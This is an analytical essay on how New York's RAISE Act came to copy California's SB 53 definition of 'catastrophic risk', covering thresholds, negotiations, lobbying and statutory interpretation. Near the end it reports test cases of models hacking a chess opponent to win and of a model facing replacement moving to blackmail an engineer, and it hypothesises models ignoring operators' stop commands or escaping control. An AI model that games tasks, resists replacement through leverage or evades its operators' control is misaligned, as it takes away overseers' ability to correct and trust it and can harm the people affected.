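When the US Department of Transportation weighs the costs and benefits of a safety measure, it values each death prevented at about $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. At that rate, a billion dollars corresponds to 73 deaths, which falls between California's first figure of a hundred and its second of fifty-one. A hundred deaths come to about $1.4 billion and fifty-one to about $700 million, so both versions are fairly close to the billion-dollar figure. The match is much worse for injuries. The department values an injury in its "serious" category at roughly a tenth of a death, so a hundred such injuries come to about $140 million, yet both states treat them as equal to a billion dollars of damage. The California analyses mention no calculation of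 this kind, and the rough agreement on deaths is probably a coincidence of round numbers.

AI companies had used much larger figures for similar purposes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used similar quantities in 2025 to define severe harm. The legislators' thresholds are at least ten times lower in lives and more than a hundred times lower in money, so they did not simply copy the industry's numbers. The lower thresholds are defensible, since a state has good reason to concern itself with an attack that kills eighty people even if a company would not call it a catastrophe.

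Both figures are therefore best understood as conventions. This is not a serious fault in itself, because a law that covers only extreme harm needs a boundary somewhere, and a round number is at least clearer to a company than "mass casualties" was. But a figure without a recorded reason is hard to defend or revise, because nobody can say what change in the world would make it wrong.

SB 53 does little to make up for this. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and recommend updates. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the fifty-person and billion-dollar thresholds will stay as they are unless legislators reopen them on their own initiative. The law also doesn't adjust the billion dollars for inflation. If prices rose by three percent a year,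 a billion dollars in 2035 would buy about what $740 million bought in 2025, so the money threshold would become a little easier to reach each year.

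## How did California's wording come to replace New York's?

New York lost its hundred-person threshold when Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole June bill with California's law. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025 but did not deliver it to her for almost six months, because lawmakers in Albany generally wait for the governor to call a bill up. According to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, she called this one up on Monday 8 December, which gave her until Friday 19 December to decide. She sent lawmakers her redline on the Tuesday.

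### The redline

Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cited two people who had read the redline and said it struck the entire bill and inserted SB 53 with minimal changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* gave the same account. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) then described a text that its staff had viewed on 11 December, and City & State obtained a draft. These accounts leave little doubt about what Hochul proposed, although her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, declined to discuss the details.

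Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, compared New York's redlines to a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out parts of a bill and sign the rest. Unlike a line-item veto, a redline has no effect unless the legislature agrees to it, but Hochul could veto the whole bill if lawmakers refused.

Lawmakers at first refused. Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that neither side would move, that the governor's office had hardly discussed a compromise, and that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. If the redline was the governor's final offer, a veto looked likely.

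The sponsors had wanted a law stronger than SB 53, which they regarded as a minimum. The largest developers would have to follow SB 53 from 1 January 2026 whatever New York did, so copying it would mainly add a second attorney general who could punish them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewrite and vetoing the bill. That somewhat understates the value of the copy, because New York could act if California were slow or unwilling to enforce its law, and New York's law would survive if California repealed its own.

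### The agreement of 19 December

The two sides settled in time for the deadline, and Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She called the agreed changes "certain clarifications" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), although they replaced nearly every line. She listed published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office. She also said that a developer reporting an incident could describe the limits of its knowledge if an unrelated party had modified its model. The amending bill has no such clause, though nothing in it stops a developer from explaining this in a report.

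The main points in dispute moved as follows.

| | June bill | Redline | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
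| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors won back the reporting deadline and a small part of the fines. They also won the new office and some changes of wording, which City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes. A developer's plan would have to explain in detail how it "handles" risks, where Hochul's draft had asked only how it "approaches" them. Bores told the magazine that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. That claim is fair for deadlines and fines, but SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and the amended law does not.

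The sponsors gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models and the computing-cost test. One of Lapowsky's sources said that dropping the distillation clause had "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained its models by distillation. The amended law can still apply to a Chinese company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, but the heaviest duties apply only if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million.

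Some accounts wrongly attribute earlier cuts to the December deal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an annual outside audit and a section protecting employees among the provisions that the amendments removed, but lawmakers had taken both out before they passed the bill in June 2025. Gounardes returned to outside checks on 15 May 2026, when he introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill on having third parties verify that developers comply with the RAISE Act.

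Lawmakers still had to pass the agreed changes. They introduced a bill on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the Assembly held the final vote on the Senate's version, S8828, on 11 March. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the bill was delivered to the governor on 20 March and that she signed it on 27 March.

### Whether anyone bargained over the casualty figure

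No public account of the talks mentions a dispute over the number of victims. Lapowsky, Axios, Dayen and City & State each listed the differences that mattered to the people they interviewed, and none included the casualty threshold. Hochul did not mention it in her memo. The sponsors' announcement, published by the New York State Senate, referred to severe risks such as help with bioweapons and "automated criminal activity", the June bill's two pathways to critical harm, but gave no figure for casualties or damage.

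The changes the negotiators made are better evidence than this silence. They argued over single words in the clause on safety plans but left California's definition of catastrophic risk unchanged. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' definitions as the same, and Cooley describes the term as copied from California. New York therefore almost certainly adopted the fifty-person threshold along with the rest of SB 53, without anyone there choosing fifty instead of a hundred.

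Neither side had much reason to contest the lower threshold. The sponsors wanted a stronger law, and the large developers already had to plan for fifty victims in California. It is less clear why the sponsors accepted the single-incident requirement and the short list of crimes, which narrowed their definition. They may have saved their limited bargaining power for the release ban and the reporting deadline, or thought a shared definition worth having. Neither sponsor gave a reason in his published comments on the deal. They may also have objected privately and lost, which would be hard to know because the public knows of the talks mostly through anonymous sources.

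Even specialists missed the change at first. In December, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that "critical differences" remained between the two states' laws, including their definitions of harm, and contrasted New York's threshold of 100 people with California's 50. The agreed amendments were about to remove that difference.

### Why the governor chose California's text

Hochul's public reason was uniformity. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes her statement that the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This is a good reason for copying a definition, because if the two states defined catastrophe differently, a developer would have to assess each model twice, once against every intentional, reckless or grossly negligent crime in New York's Penal Law and once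 against California's four crimes and its cyberattack clause. The tests might be much the same, but the developer's lawyers would have to defend two sets of conclusions.

Uniformity is a weaker reason for the other changes. New York could have adopted California's definition and still kept its ban on releasing dangerous models. Hochul accepted New York's shorter reporting deadline, a new office and higher fines for repeat violations, so she did not require complete uniformity. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final law takes some key definitions from California's but differs markedly from it elsewhere.

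Technology companies had been making the same argument. Axios reported that AI companies and startups were urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, the industry's lobbying group in New York, told City & State that if the two states had similar frameworks, "we've just created a national standard". Because the governor's stated reason matched the industry's request, it is hard to tell how much of her decision came from persuasion rather than pressure.

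The bill did face industry pressure. Transformer reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. The bill's sponsors said opponents had spent millions against it but gave no breakdown. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, who was facing reelection in 2026.

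Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums so long as it does not coordinate with candidates), had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In the week of the redline, it began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, and attacked the RAISE Act by name. Lapowsky suggested that the group might also have been aiming at Hochul, since the primary was still many months away. An anonymous source who had read the redline told Lapowsky that their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared Hochul. But Hochul sent the redline on the Tuesday of that week, so the advertisement had little time to change her mind. The promised $100 million came earlier and is a more plausible influence.

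Devoe, speaking for Hochul's office, told Lapowsky that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged legislation on its merits. No published document contradicts this, and the bill's supporters also raised money for her, including $250,000 at a fundraiser Bores held. Dayen's sources suggested that she had delayed the bill to collect as much as possible from both sides. That would explain the delay better than it explains the rewrite, and the only evidence anyone has offered for it is the timing.

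One report complicates the claim that lobbyists dictated the text. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, in its talks with lawmakers, had preferred some of the June bill's language to SB 53's, and that the redline did not reflect those preferences. Lapowsky does not identify the language, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. If Hochul had simply been doing what the local lobby asked, she would presumably have kept the parts it liked. Instead she copied SB 53 wholesale, which suggests that she valued having the same text as California. This does not rule out influence by the larger AI companies, which may have cared more about avoiding a second set of rules than about the wording of either.

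President Trump's executive order is a weaker explanation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the order set out a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with that policy. Trump signed it on 11 December, two days after Governor Hochul's redline, so the signing cannot have prompted her proposal. The expectation of an order might have, since Trump had said earlier that week that he would sign one, and an attempt in Congress to block state AI rules through the annual defense bill had just failed.

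A copy of California's law would also have been somewhat easier to defend in court. Davis Wright Tremaine expected federal lawyers to argue that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce, and that forcing companies to publish safety frameworks compels speech. Matching California would weaken the patchwork argument but not the speech argument, since companies would still have to publish frameworks.

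Hochul never cited the order as a reason for softening the bill. She presented her signature as a rebuke to Washington, writing on X that she cared about protecting people from AI's harms and the federal government did not. If she had mainly wanted to avoid a Justice Department lawsuit, a veto would have served her better. Dayen feared that by weakening the bill, she might make federal efforts to override state rules unnecessary.

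The sponsors accepted a text they disliked because time was short. An unsigned bill would have died at the end of the year, and Hochul left lawmakers less than two weeks to bargain by calling this one up on 8 December. If she had vetoed it, they would have needed two thirds of each house to override her, or had to start again in January. Hochul also had something to lose, because a veto days after Trump's order would have made her the governor who killed an AI safety bill just as Washington was telling states to stop passing them. That risk probably helped the sponsors win back the reporting deadline and obtain the new office.

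The delay also mattered because there was no California law to copy until Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. If Hochul had called up the June bill in early July, California's draft would still have had a threshold of more than a hundred people, and the single-incident requirement would not yet have been in its final form. By December she had a law that another large state had enacted and that the leading developers were preparing to follow.

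The desire for uniformity with California therefore explains the new definition well, and the deadline explains why the sponsors agreed to it. Industry opposition seems the more natural explanation for the removal of the release ban, since a shared definition did not require removing the ban. Bloomberg Government reported that the redline would remove key provisions the industry opposed. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether donations or the super PAC made the difference.

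### Eight days in March 2026

Because the amendments were slow to pass, the June bill's ninety-day delay ran out on 19 March 2026, before Hochul signed the postponement on 27 March.

Lawmakers had planned for the June date. The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, changes "on the ninetieth day" to "January 1, 2027" in its third section. Its fifth section makes that change effective immediately, while the new definitions take effect on the new date. This would have worked if Hochul had signed the bill by 18 March. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, but the legislature did not deliver it to her until 20 March.

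On the plain wording, the June text was in force from 19 to 26 March, so its definition of critical harm, with a threshold of a hundred people, applied in New York for eight days. An unofficial copy of the statute at Counsel Stack carries the June definition with the note "Effective March 19, 2026". The New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026), a page of the state's online statute book, lists a revision dated 20 March between those of 26 December and 3 April. That date is consistent with an update made when the June text took effect, but does not prove it on its own.

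New York bills often include a clause that makes a change apply from an earlier date. The amending bill has no such clause, so it did not retroactively change the law for the eight days.

Lawyers had noticed the date in December but drew different conclusions from it. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law would become enforceable in the spring, ninety days after the signing. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* gave the same ninety-day period and described the June bill's duties and fines as the ones that would apply. An analysis in the National Law Review noted that the enacted text differed from the agreed one, but concentrated on the agreed text because it expected that version to govern from January 2027. That was the better practical advice, but it assumed that the amendments would pass in time.

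Hardly anyone remarked on the act's effective date when it arrived. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) recorded that the act entered into force on 19 March "with a grace period". However, the entry describes the law as amended, including its $500 million revenue test, and Hochul had not yet signed the amendments on that date. The June bill had no grace period of that kind. Morrison Foerster later wrote that enforcement was "now delayed" until January 2027, and Cooley gave only the new date. Neither firm mentioned the week between 19 March and the signature.

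In theory, a company could still be penalized for something it did in those eight days. When the legislature repeals a law, New York's General Construction Law, which sets default rules for reading the state's statutes, preserves penalties already incurred under it. If a large developer had learned of a safety incident on 20 March and not reported it within 72 hours, the attorney general could argue that the developer owed a fine under the June bill, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation. The developer would answer that both houses had voted for the postponement before the June text took effect and that the governor had announced a different law in December. A judge would probably sympathize with the developer, and an attorney general seems to have little reason to bring such a case.

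The amending bill changes the June text's starting date as though that date had not yet passed, and it does not suspend a law already in force. A very literal reader could argue that a new starting date cannot stop a law that has already started, so the June text, with its old definition, would bind developers until the end of 2026. Courts generally avoid readings that defeat a statute's obvious purpose, and the purpose here was to impose no duties until 2027. The state's statute book gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the new text.

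## What counts as "catastrophic risk" in the amended law?

Section 1420(3) of the amended law, as printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk in one sentence with three pathways, then lists three exclusions. The state's online statute book already has the new wording (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). The definition differs from the June bill's definition of critical harm as follows.

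| Part of the definition | June bill | Amended law | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the term names | A harm | A foreseeable and material risk of a harm | Changes the sentences that use the term |
| People | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than fifty | Wider |
| Money | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, ignoring lost equity value | Narrower |
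| Grouping of losses | No limit | A single incident | Narrower |
| Whose conduct | A large developer's use, storage or release | Any frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment | Mostly wider |
| Causal link | Caused or materially enabled | Will materially contribute to | Somewhat wider |
| Harm by another person | Three-part test | No special test | Wider |
| Weapons | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | Narrower |
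| A model acting alone | No meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower |
| Its conduct | Most Penal Law crimes | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Mostly narrower |
| Loss of control | Something to test for | A pathway of its own | Wider |
| Exclusions | None | Three | Narrower |

The amendments generally loosened the required connection between a developer and a disaster, but they also narrowed which disasters qualify. The exceptions to that narrowing are the lower casualty figure and the new control pathway.

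### From a harm to a risk

In the amended law, "catastrophic risk" means a danger, which can exist for years without hurting anyone, whereas "critical harm" in the June bill meant an event, such as the deaths of a hundred people in a qualifying way.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law defines neither word. In New York injury cases, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, so a developer could not escape the definition by choosing not to look for risks. A material risk is, roughly, one large enough to affect a sensible person's decisions. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, though a one-in-ten chance of a nerve agent attack plainly would be and a one-in-a-billion chance plainly would not.

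The June bill put its risk test outside the definition of critical harm, in phrases such as "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Whether a risk is unreasonable normally depends on how useful the product is and what it would cost to make it safer. Whether a risk is material, the test in the amended law, depends mainly on its size. A model that greatly speeds up vaccine research but carries a weapons risk that nobody knows how to remove might therefore pose no unreasonable risk under the June bill and still pose a catastrophic risk under the amended law.

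Because the amended law now defines "catastrophic risk" as a kind of material risk, some of its sentences are awkward when the definition replaces the term. One reportable incident involves a deceptive model that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which then means a material increase in a material risk. A court would probably read "catastrophic risk" there as the chance of a disaster.

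The change could alter a result in two places. The first is the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk while its own staff put the chance of a disaster at one in 50,000, the statement may be legally true because the risk is too small to be material. Most people, though, would take it to mean that there was no danger at all.

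The second is the duty to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The June bill made any known critical harm reportable. The amended law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include risks that nobody could have foreseen, so this clause would not cover a disaster resulting from one, although other clauses might. *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that it was unclear whether the harm is limited to the thresholds in the definition. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's help to make a nerve agent that could kill hundreds, and its release injures nine people. The risk has materialized if that means the feared attack took place, but not if it means that more than fifty people were hurt. The letter was about an August 2025 draft of SB 53, but the clause is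 in both final laws word for word.

### The amount of harm

New York took the threshold of "more than fifty people" from California's text, along with the rest of the definition. Deaths and serious injuries still count together toward that threshold, but New York still can't combine casualties with monetary damage to reach a threshold. The damage threshold changed from "at least" to "more than" $1 billion, which matters only if the damage is exactly $1 billion.

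Like the June bill, the amended law leaves "serious injury" undefined. But it also uses "bodily injury" for some reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" for incidents that a developer must disclose within 24 hours. Courts usually presume that legislators who chose different terms meant different things. "Serious physical injury" is the Penal Law's term, so the state could argue that "serious injury" is wider and covers, for example, severe psychological harm. A developer would answer, probably correctly, that New York copied all three terms from California without considering its own Penal Law.

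The amended law's definition of property, "tangible or intangible property", is circular but makes clear that assets such as bank deposits and patents count. The law is less clear about lost income. The June bill referred to "damages", the word lawyers use for compensation, while the amended law requires damage to property or its loss. If a cyberattack closed an airport for a week and airlines lost $1.5 billion in ticket sales, but no aircraft or money they already had, the state would have a harder case under the amended law.

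The June bill left open whether a fall in share prices counts, but section 1423 excludes "loss of value of equity", so the four-billion-dollar fall in the payments company's shares now clearly misses the threshold. The exclusion covers only a loss of value. A model that stole $1.2 billion worth of shares from brokerage accounts would still have caused a loss of property, since the owners would no longer have the shares. The section doesn't mention bonds or cryptocurrencies, so a developer would have to argue that a fall in their price is not damage to property.

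The harm must also arise from "a single incident", another term the law does not define. One release of a pathogen that kills people for months is most naturally a single incident. The year-long fraud that took $3,000 from each of 400,000 people is much harder to describe that way, although it would have met the June bill's money threshold. California's drafting history also helps the developer. According to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that listing a scheme or course of conduct beside a single incident was contradictory and greatly expanded the bill. California's legislators then deleted the reference to a scheme or course of conduct. A New York judge would look first at what New York's legislators intended, but they left almost no record on this point.

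### The developer's part in it

The amended definition includes "development", which removes the doubt New York's legislators created by deleting "creation" from the June bill. The new definition would cover a model that escaped during training and attacked other companies' systems, if the harm were large enough.

The causal wording is also looser. Suppose a group was a month away from making a chemical weapon without help, and a model cut that to a week. The model contributed to the attack, perhaps materially, but it's doubtful that it enabled the attack, since the group was about to carry it out anyway.

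The amended law drops the June bill's three-part test for harm caused by another person. Its definition of the risk still requires foreseeability, but the law no longer requires that the developer could have prevented or mitigated the harm. This suits a law that mostly requires disclosure, since the public has an interest in knowing about dangers that a company can't remove.

One change favors developers. The June bill's automated-crime pathway could cover a crime by a smaller model, but the amended law requires the frontier model itself to do one of the listed things. If a frontier model wrote the code for a small trading bot that then stole two billion dollars, the theft would not be the frontier model's conduct in the ordinary sense.

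### The three pathways

The weapons pathway now requires the model to provide "expert-level assistance". This could describe the quality of the help or the kind of person an attacker would otherwise have needed. In its September 2025 analysis, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection favored the second reading, describing each pathway as a capability that had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. On either reading, elementary help falls outside the definition, even if it was decisive. For example, a model that pointed out a mistake any chemistry student would have spotted, but that had stopped a would-be poisoner for months, may have materially enabled the attack under the June bill without giving expert-level assistance under the amended law.

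The amended law also replaces the "use" of a weapon with its "release". "Release" suits a gas or a germ better than a nuclear bomb, but a court is very unlikely to exclude detonating a bomb, because the same clause lists nuclear weapons.

The second pathway covers a model acting alone. Under the June bill, it applied only if no person had meaningfully intervened. Under the amended law, meaningful human oversight or supervision also takes the conduct outside the pathway. An employee who reads an agent's logs every evening but never changes anything is supervising it without intervening. The state could argue that supervision that missed a billion-dollar theft was not meaningful, and in many cases that would be persuasive.

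The amended law's list of crimes is much shorter, omitting manslaughter, arson, kidnapping and criminal mischief (deliberate or reckless property damage). If a model running a railway deliberately wrecked $1.2 billion worth of trains without hurting anyone, its conduct would have met the June bill's definition. Under the amended law, that conduct is not murder, assault, extortion or theft, and it would be hard to call a cyberattack if the model already had authority over the trains.

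"Cyberattack" is the only item on the list that need not be a crime, so a court does not have to work out what a human in the model's place would have intended, as it must for the four crimes. But neither state's AI law defines the term, which leaves unclear whether an accidental overload of a hospital network is an attack. The July draft of SB 53 also covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack. The Chamber of Commerce coalition and the Business Software Alliance objected to that phrase, and legislators removed it. An attack by a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant therefore remains outside the definition, as it was in the June bill.

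The third pathway, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", is new to the definition. In the June bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, developers had to test for evasion of control, but a resulting harm counted only if it involved a weapon or a crime. Under the new pathway, the model's conduct need not be criminal. If a model that manages a power grid ignored an operator's command to stop and caused more than a billion dollars of damage, the case would qualify regardless of the model's state of mind. This pathway might also cover the railway case, if the model was disobeying its operator when it wrecked the trains.

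The law defines neither "evading" nor "control". Because of the word "or", it covers a model that escapes its developer's control while still obeying its user. It does not clearly cover a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, because the user, rather than the model, is getting around the developer's controls.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds to this pathway the condition that the evasion must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute uses those words only in its list of reportable incidents, where they apply to deceptive models. Including them in the definition of catastrophic risk would make the definition circular.

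### The exclusions

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if something "substantially similar" is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. It therefore covers a page repeated from a chemistry textbook, but probably not a working procedure that a model assembles from forty published papers, because nobody has published the procedure in that form. A developer also can't use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

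The exclusion applies only to information. If a model breaks into a bank using a publicly available technique, the harm comes from what the model did, so the exclusion does not protect the developer.

The second exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government", such as a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. It doesn't mention state or foreign governments, and it doesn't exclude unlawful federal activity. The third is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems to add little beyond reassurance.

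These exclusions came from California's negotiations with industry. In July 2025 the Chamber of Commerce coalition asked legislators to leave out blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, nonmaterial contributions and cyber threats. By September California's bill excluded public information, lawful federal activity and nonmaterial contributions, and the committee's staff listed these among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks stayed in. New York's June bill had none of the three exclusions, and its legislature adopted them all when it copied California's text.

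### The same text in California

New York's definition of catastrophic risk is the same as the one in California's SB 53 as enacted, except that New York writes out "fifty" and omits the numerals California adds after "one billion dollars". The two laws also define property the same way, and their exclusions of lost equity value are the same in substance.

The text around the definition differs between the two laws in ways that could affect how courts read it. California's findings describe catastrophic risks as coming "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. New York's version of that finding ends at "catastrophic risks". SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's law does not, and the state's courts have traditionally read statutes that impose penalties narrowly. In a close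 case, such as whether two attacks an hour apart are one incident, a California court would have somewhat more reason than a New York court to side with the state.

SB 53 has a second definition of catastrophic risk, in the part that protects employees who report dangers. It is worded almost the same as the first but applies to every foundation model a frontier developer makes, including those below the 10^26 threshold. New York did not copy that part, so the RAISE Act has only one definition.

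### Four crimes in two criminal codes

The amended law refers to "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft", as SB 53 does. Unlike the June bill, it doesn't mention the penal law. Presumably a New York court would use New York's Penal Law to define these crimes and a California court would use California's Penal Code, which defines them differently.

California's code uses "theft" as its general term for stealing. New York calls the general crime larceny, and its main offense with "theft" in the title is theft of services, such as leaving a restaurant without paying. A developer reading the law very literally could therefore argue that its list leaves out larceny. That argument should fail because the list includes "theft by false pretense", and New York's larceny statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 155.05*, covers obtaining property by false pretenses.

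The New York and California definitions still differ slightly on fraud. In California, false pretenses include a promise that the speaker never meant to keep. New York treats larceny by false promise separately and requires stronger proof of the speaker's intent. California's definition might therefore more easily cover a model that raised a billion dollars by falsely promising to build a factory.

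New York is more explicit about data, since Article 155 of its Penal Law lists "computer data" and computer programs as property that a person can steal. This helps establish the crime, but the state must still show a billion dollars of loss under the AI law's definition of property.

New York has no separate crime called extortion. It treats obtaining property by threats as a form of larceny, although prosecutors who charge larceny by extortion must prove that form, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*. California's crime is broader because it also includes using force or fear to obtain an official act from a public officer. If a model threatened to release a governor's private messages unless the governor shut down a pipeline, that could be extortion in California. In New York it would more likely be coercion, which is not on the list.

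The difference in how the two states define assault matters most. In California, assault is an unlawful attempt to injure someone by a person with the present ability to do it, so the crime is complete even if the blow misses. In New York, assault requires an actual injury. This makes no difference when the harm is more than fifty casualties, because people have been hurt, but it could matter when the harm is to property. If a model crashed a drone at a crowded stadium, missed everyone and started a fire that destroyed the $1.2 billion building, the attack could be an assault under California law but would be an attempted assault under New York law.

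Recklessly injuring someone is assault in the third degree in New York, but California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Williams* (2001) that recklessness is not enough for assault. If a model operating fairground rides detected a fault, kept the rides running and seriously injured sixty people, that would look like assault in New York but probably not in California.

**Murder.** The comparison is partly reversed for killings. California treats a killing as murder when the killer knew that the conduct endangered life and consciously disregarded the danger. New York would usually treat this as manslaughter, and it counts a reckless killing as murder only for a few extreme forms of recklessness. But a person who recklessly kills has also recklessly caused an injury, so New York could try to cover the same case as assault.

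These definitions can also change separately. FindLaw's *PEN § 155.05 Larceny*, current to January 2026, includes language on fraudulently obtaining title to someone's home. When New York's legislators expand the definition of larceny, they may also expand their AI law without mentioning it, while California's law stays the same.

A court might avoid these differences by giving each crime a generic meaning, as the US Supreme Court did with "burglary" in a federal sentencing law in *Taylor v. United States* (1990). New York copied the text for uniformity, which supports that approach. Courts also often follow another state's established reading of a statute that their own legislature has borrowed, but California's law had been in force for less than three months when New York borrowed from it, and there was no body of case law to follow. For a developer, the practical approach is to plan for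 whichever state's crime is broader. The differences would matter mainly in a dispute about an actual incident.

### Whether the definition is too vague

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made the main objection in a letter that the July 2025 committee analysis reproduces. The group called the definition "vague and overreaching", complaining that companies could not tell what it covered and that it covered hypothetical dangers. It argued that regulators and whistleblowers would apply the definition subjectively, and that companies might face investigation over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". The group was writing about an early text of SB 53, and the phrase it criticized as vague, "materially likely", does not appear in the definition as the July analysis summarizes it.

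The complaint about hypothetical dangers is the weaker of the two. A law meant to prevent disasters has to address harm that hasn't happened yet, and waiting for proof here would mean waiting for more than fifty casualties. The September analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on this "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

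The staff also offered evidence that the dangers were real, but its quality was uneven. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic pathogens and get instructions for producing them within an hour. The exercise showed that the safeguards were weak, but nobody made a pathogen, and some of the information may already have been public. In another case, researchers modified a drug-design system and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents in six hours, but that was a specialized tool, which the final law would not cover.

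The evidence on loss of control came from tests. In one, models that were losing at chess hacked their opponent to make it forfeit. In another, a model expecting to be replaced showed an intention to blackmail the engineer responsible. The staff acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about how much danger such behavior implied. A California State Senate press release for SB 53 also cited the finding by Newsom's expert group that evidence was growing for both loss of control and weapons risks. This evidence was enough to justify requiring companies to assess the risk, even though it could not show how likely a disaster was.

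The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The Business Software Alliance argued that "materially contribute" might be impossible to determine and that the definitions gave developers no "measurable threshold" for assessing a model. Later amendments addressed some of these objections. They removed the words about assisting in a cyberattack, folded a separate definition of "dangerous capability" into the main one, and replaced "limited" human intervention with the stricter wording about no meaningful oversight. But they kept "materially contribute", as well as "evade", which the group had also criticized.

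A large frontier developer must set its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, rather than apply the law's definition directly to each model. The state can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework. For instance, a company might decide that a model crosses its threshold if novices using it complete a laboratory planning test as well as trained biologists, which is measurable even though "expert-level assistance" is not. The ban on false statements about risk also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

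Anthropic apparently thought the definition workable. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis, the company supported SB 53 and wrote that the bill's requirements would formalize what it and other frontier companies already did. Three months earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark had complained of unclear definitions in New York's June bill. Anthropic favored SB 53's approach as a whole, so its support is weaker evidence about the definition itself, but a developer that expected to comply with the law would have had good reason to object if it found the definition too vague.

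Company thresholds don't help much after an incident, when a developer may have to decide within 72 hours whether the event meets the legal definition. The developer would have to judge whether a model's help was expert-level, or whether an attack that injured nine people counts as a catastrophic risk that materialized. The text Hochul preferred is more specific than the June bill about crimes and lost share value, but it leaves these questions open.

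New York can answer some of these questions through rulemaking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which California's law does not give its overseeing agency. The department could not change the fifty-person threshold by rule, but it could probably publish a working definition of a single incident or of expert-level assistance. Developers would then have clearer instructions in New York, but the same statutory wording could come to mean different things in the two states.

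## Which events would cross the line under each definition?

No court or agency has applied either definition to an event. The conclusions below are interpretations of the two texts, and a judge could disagree with them.

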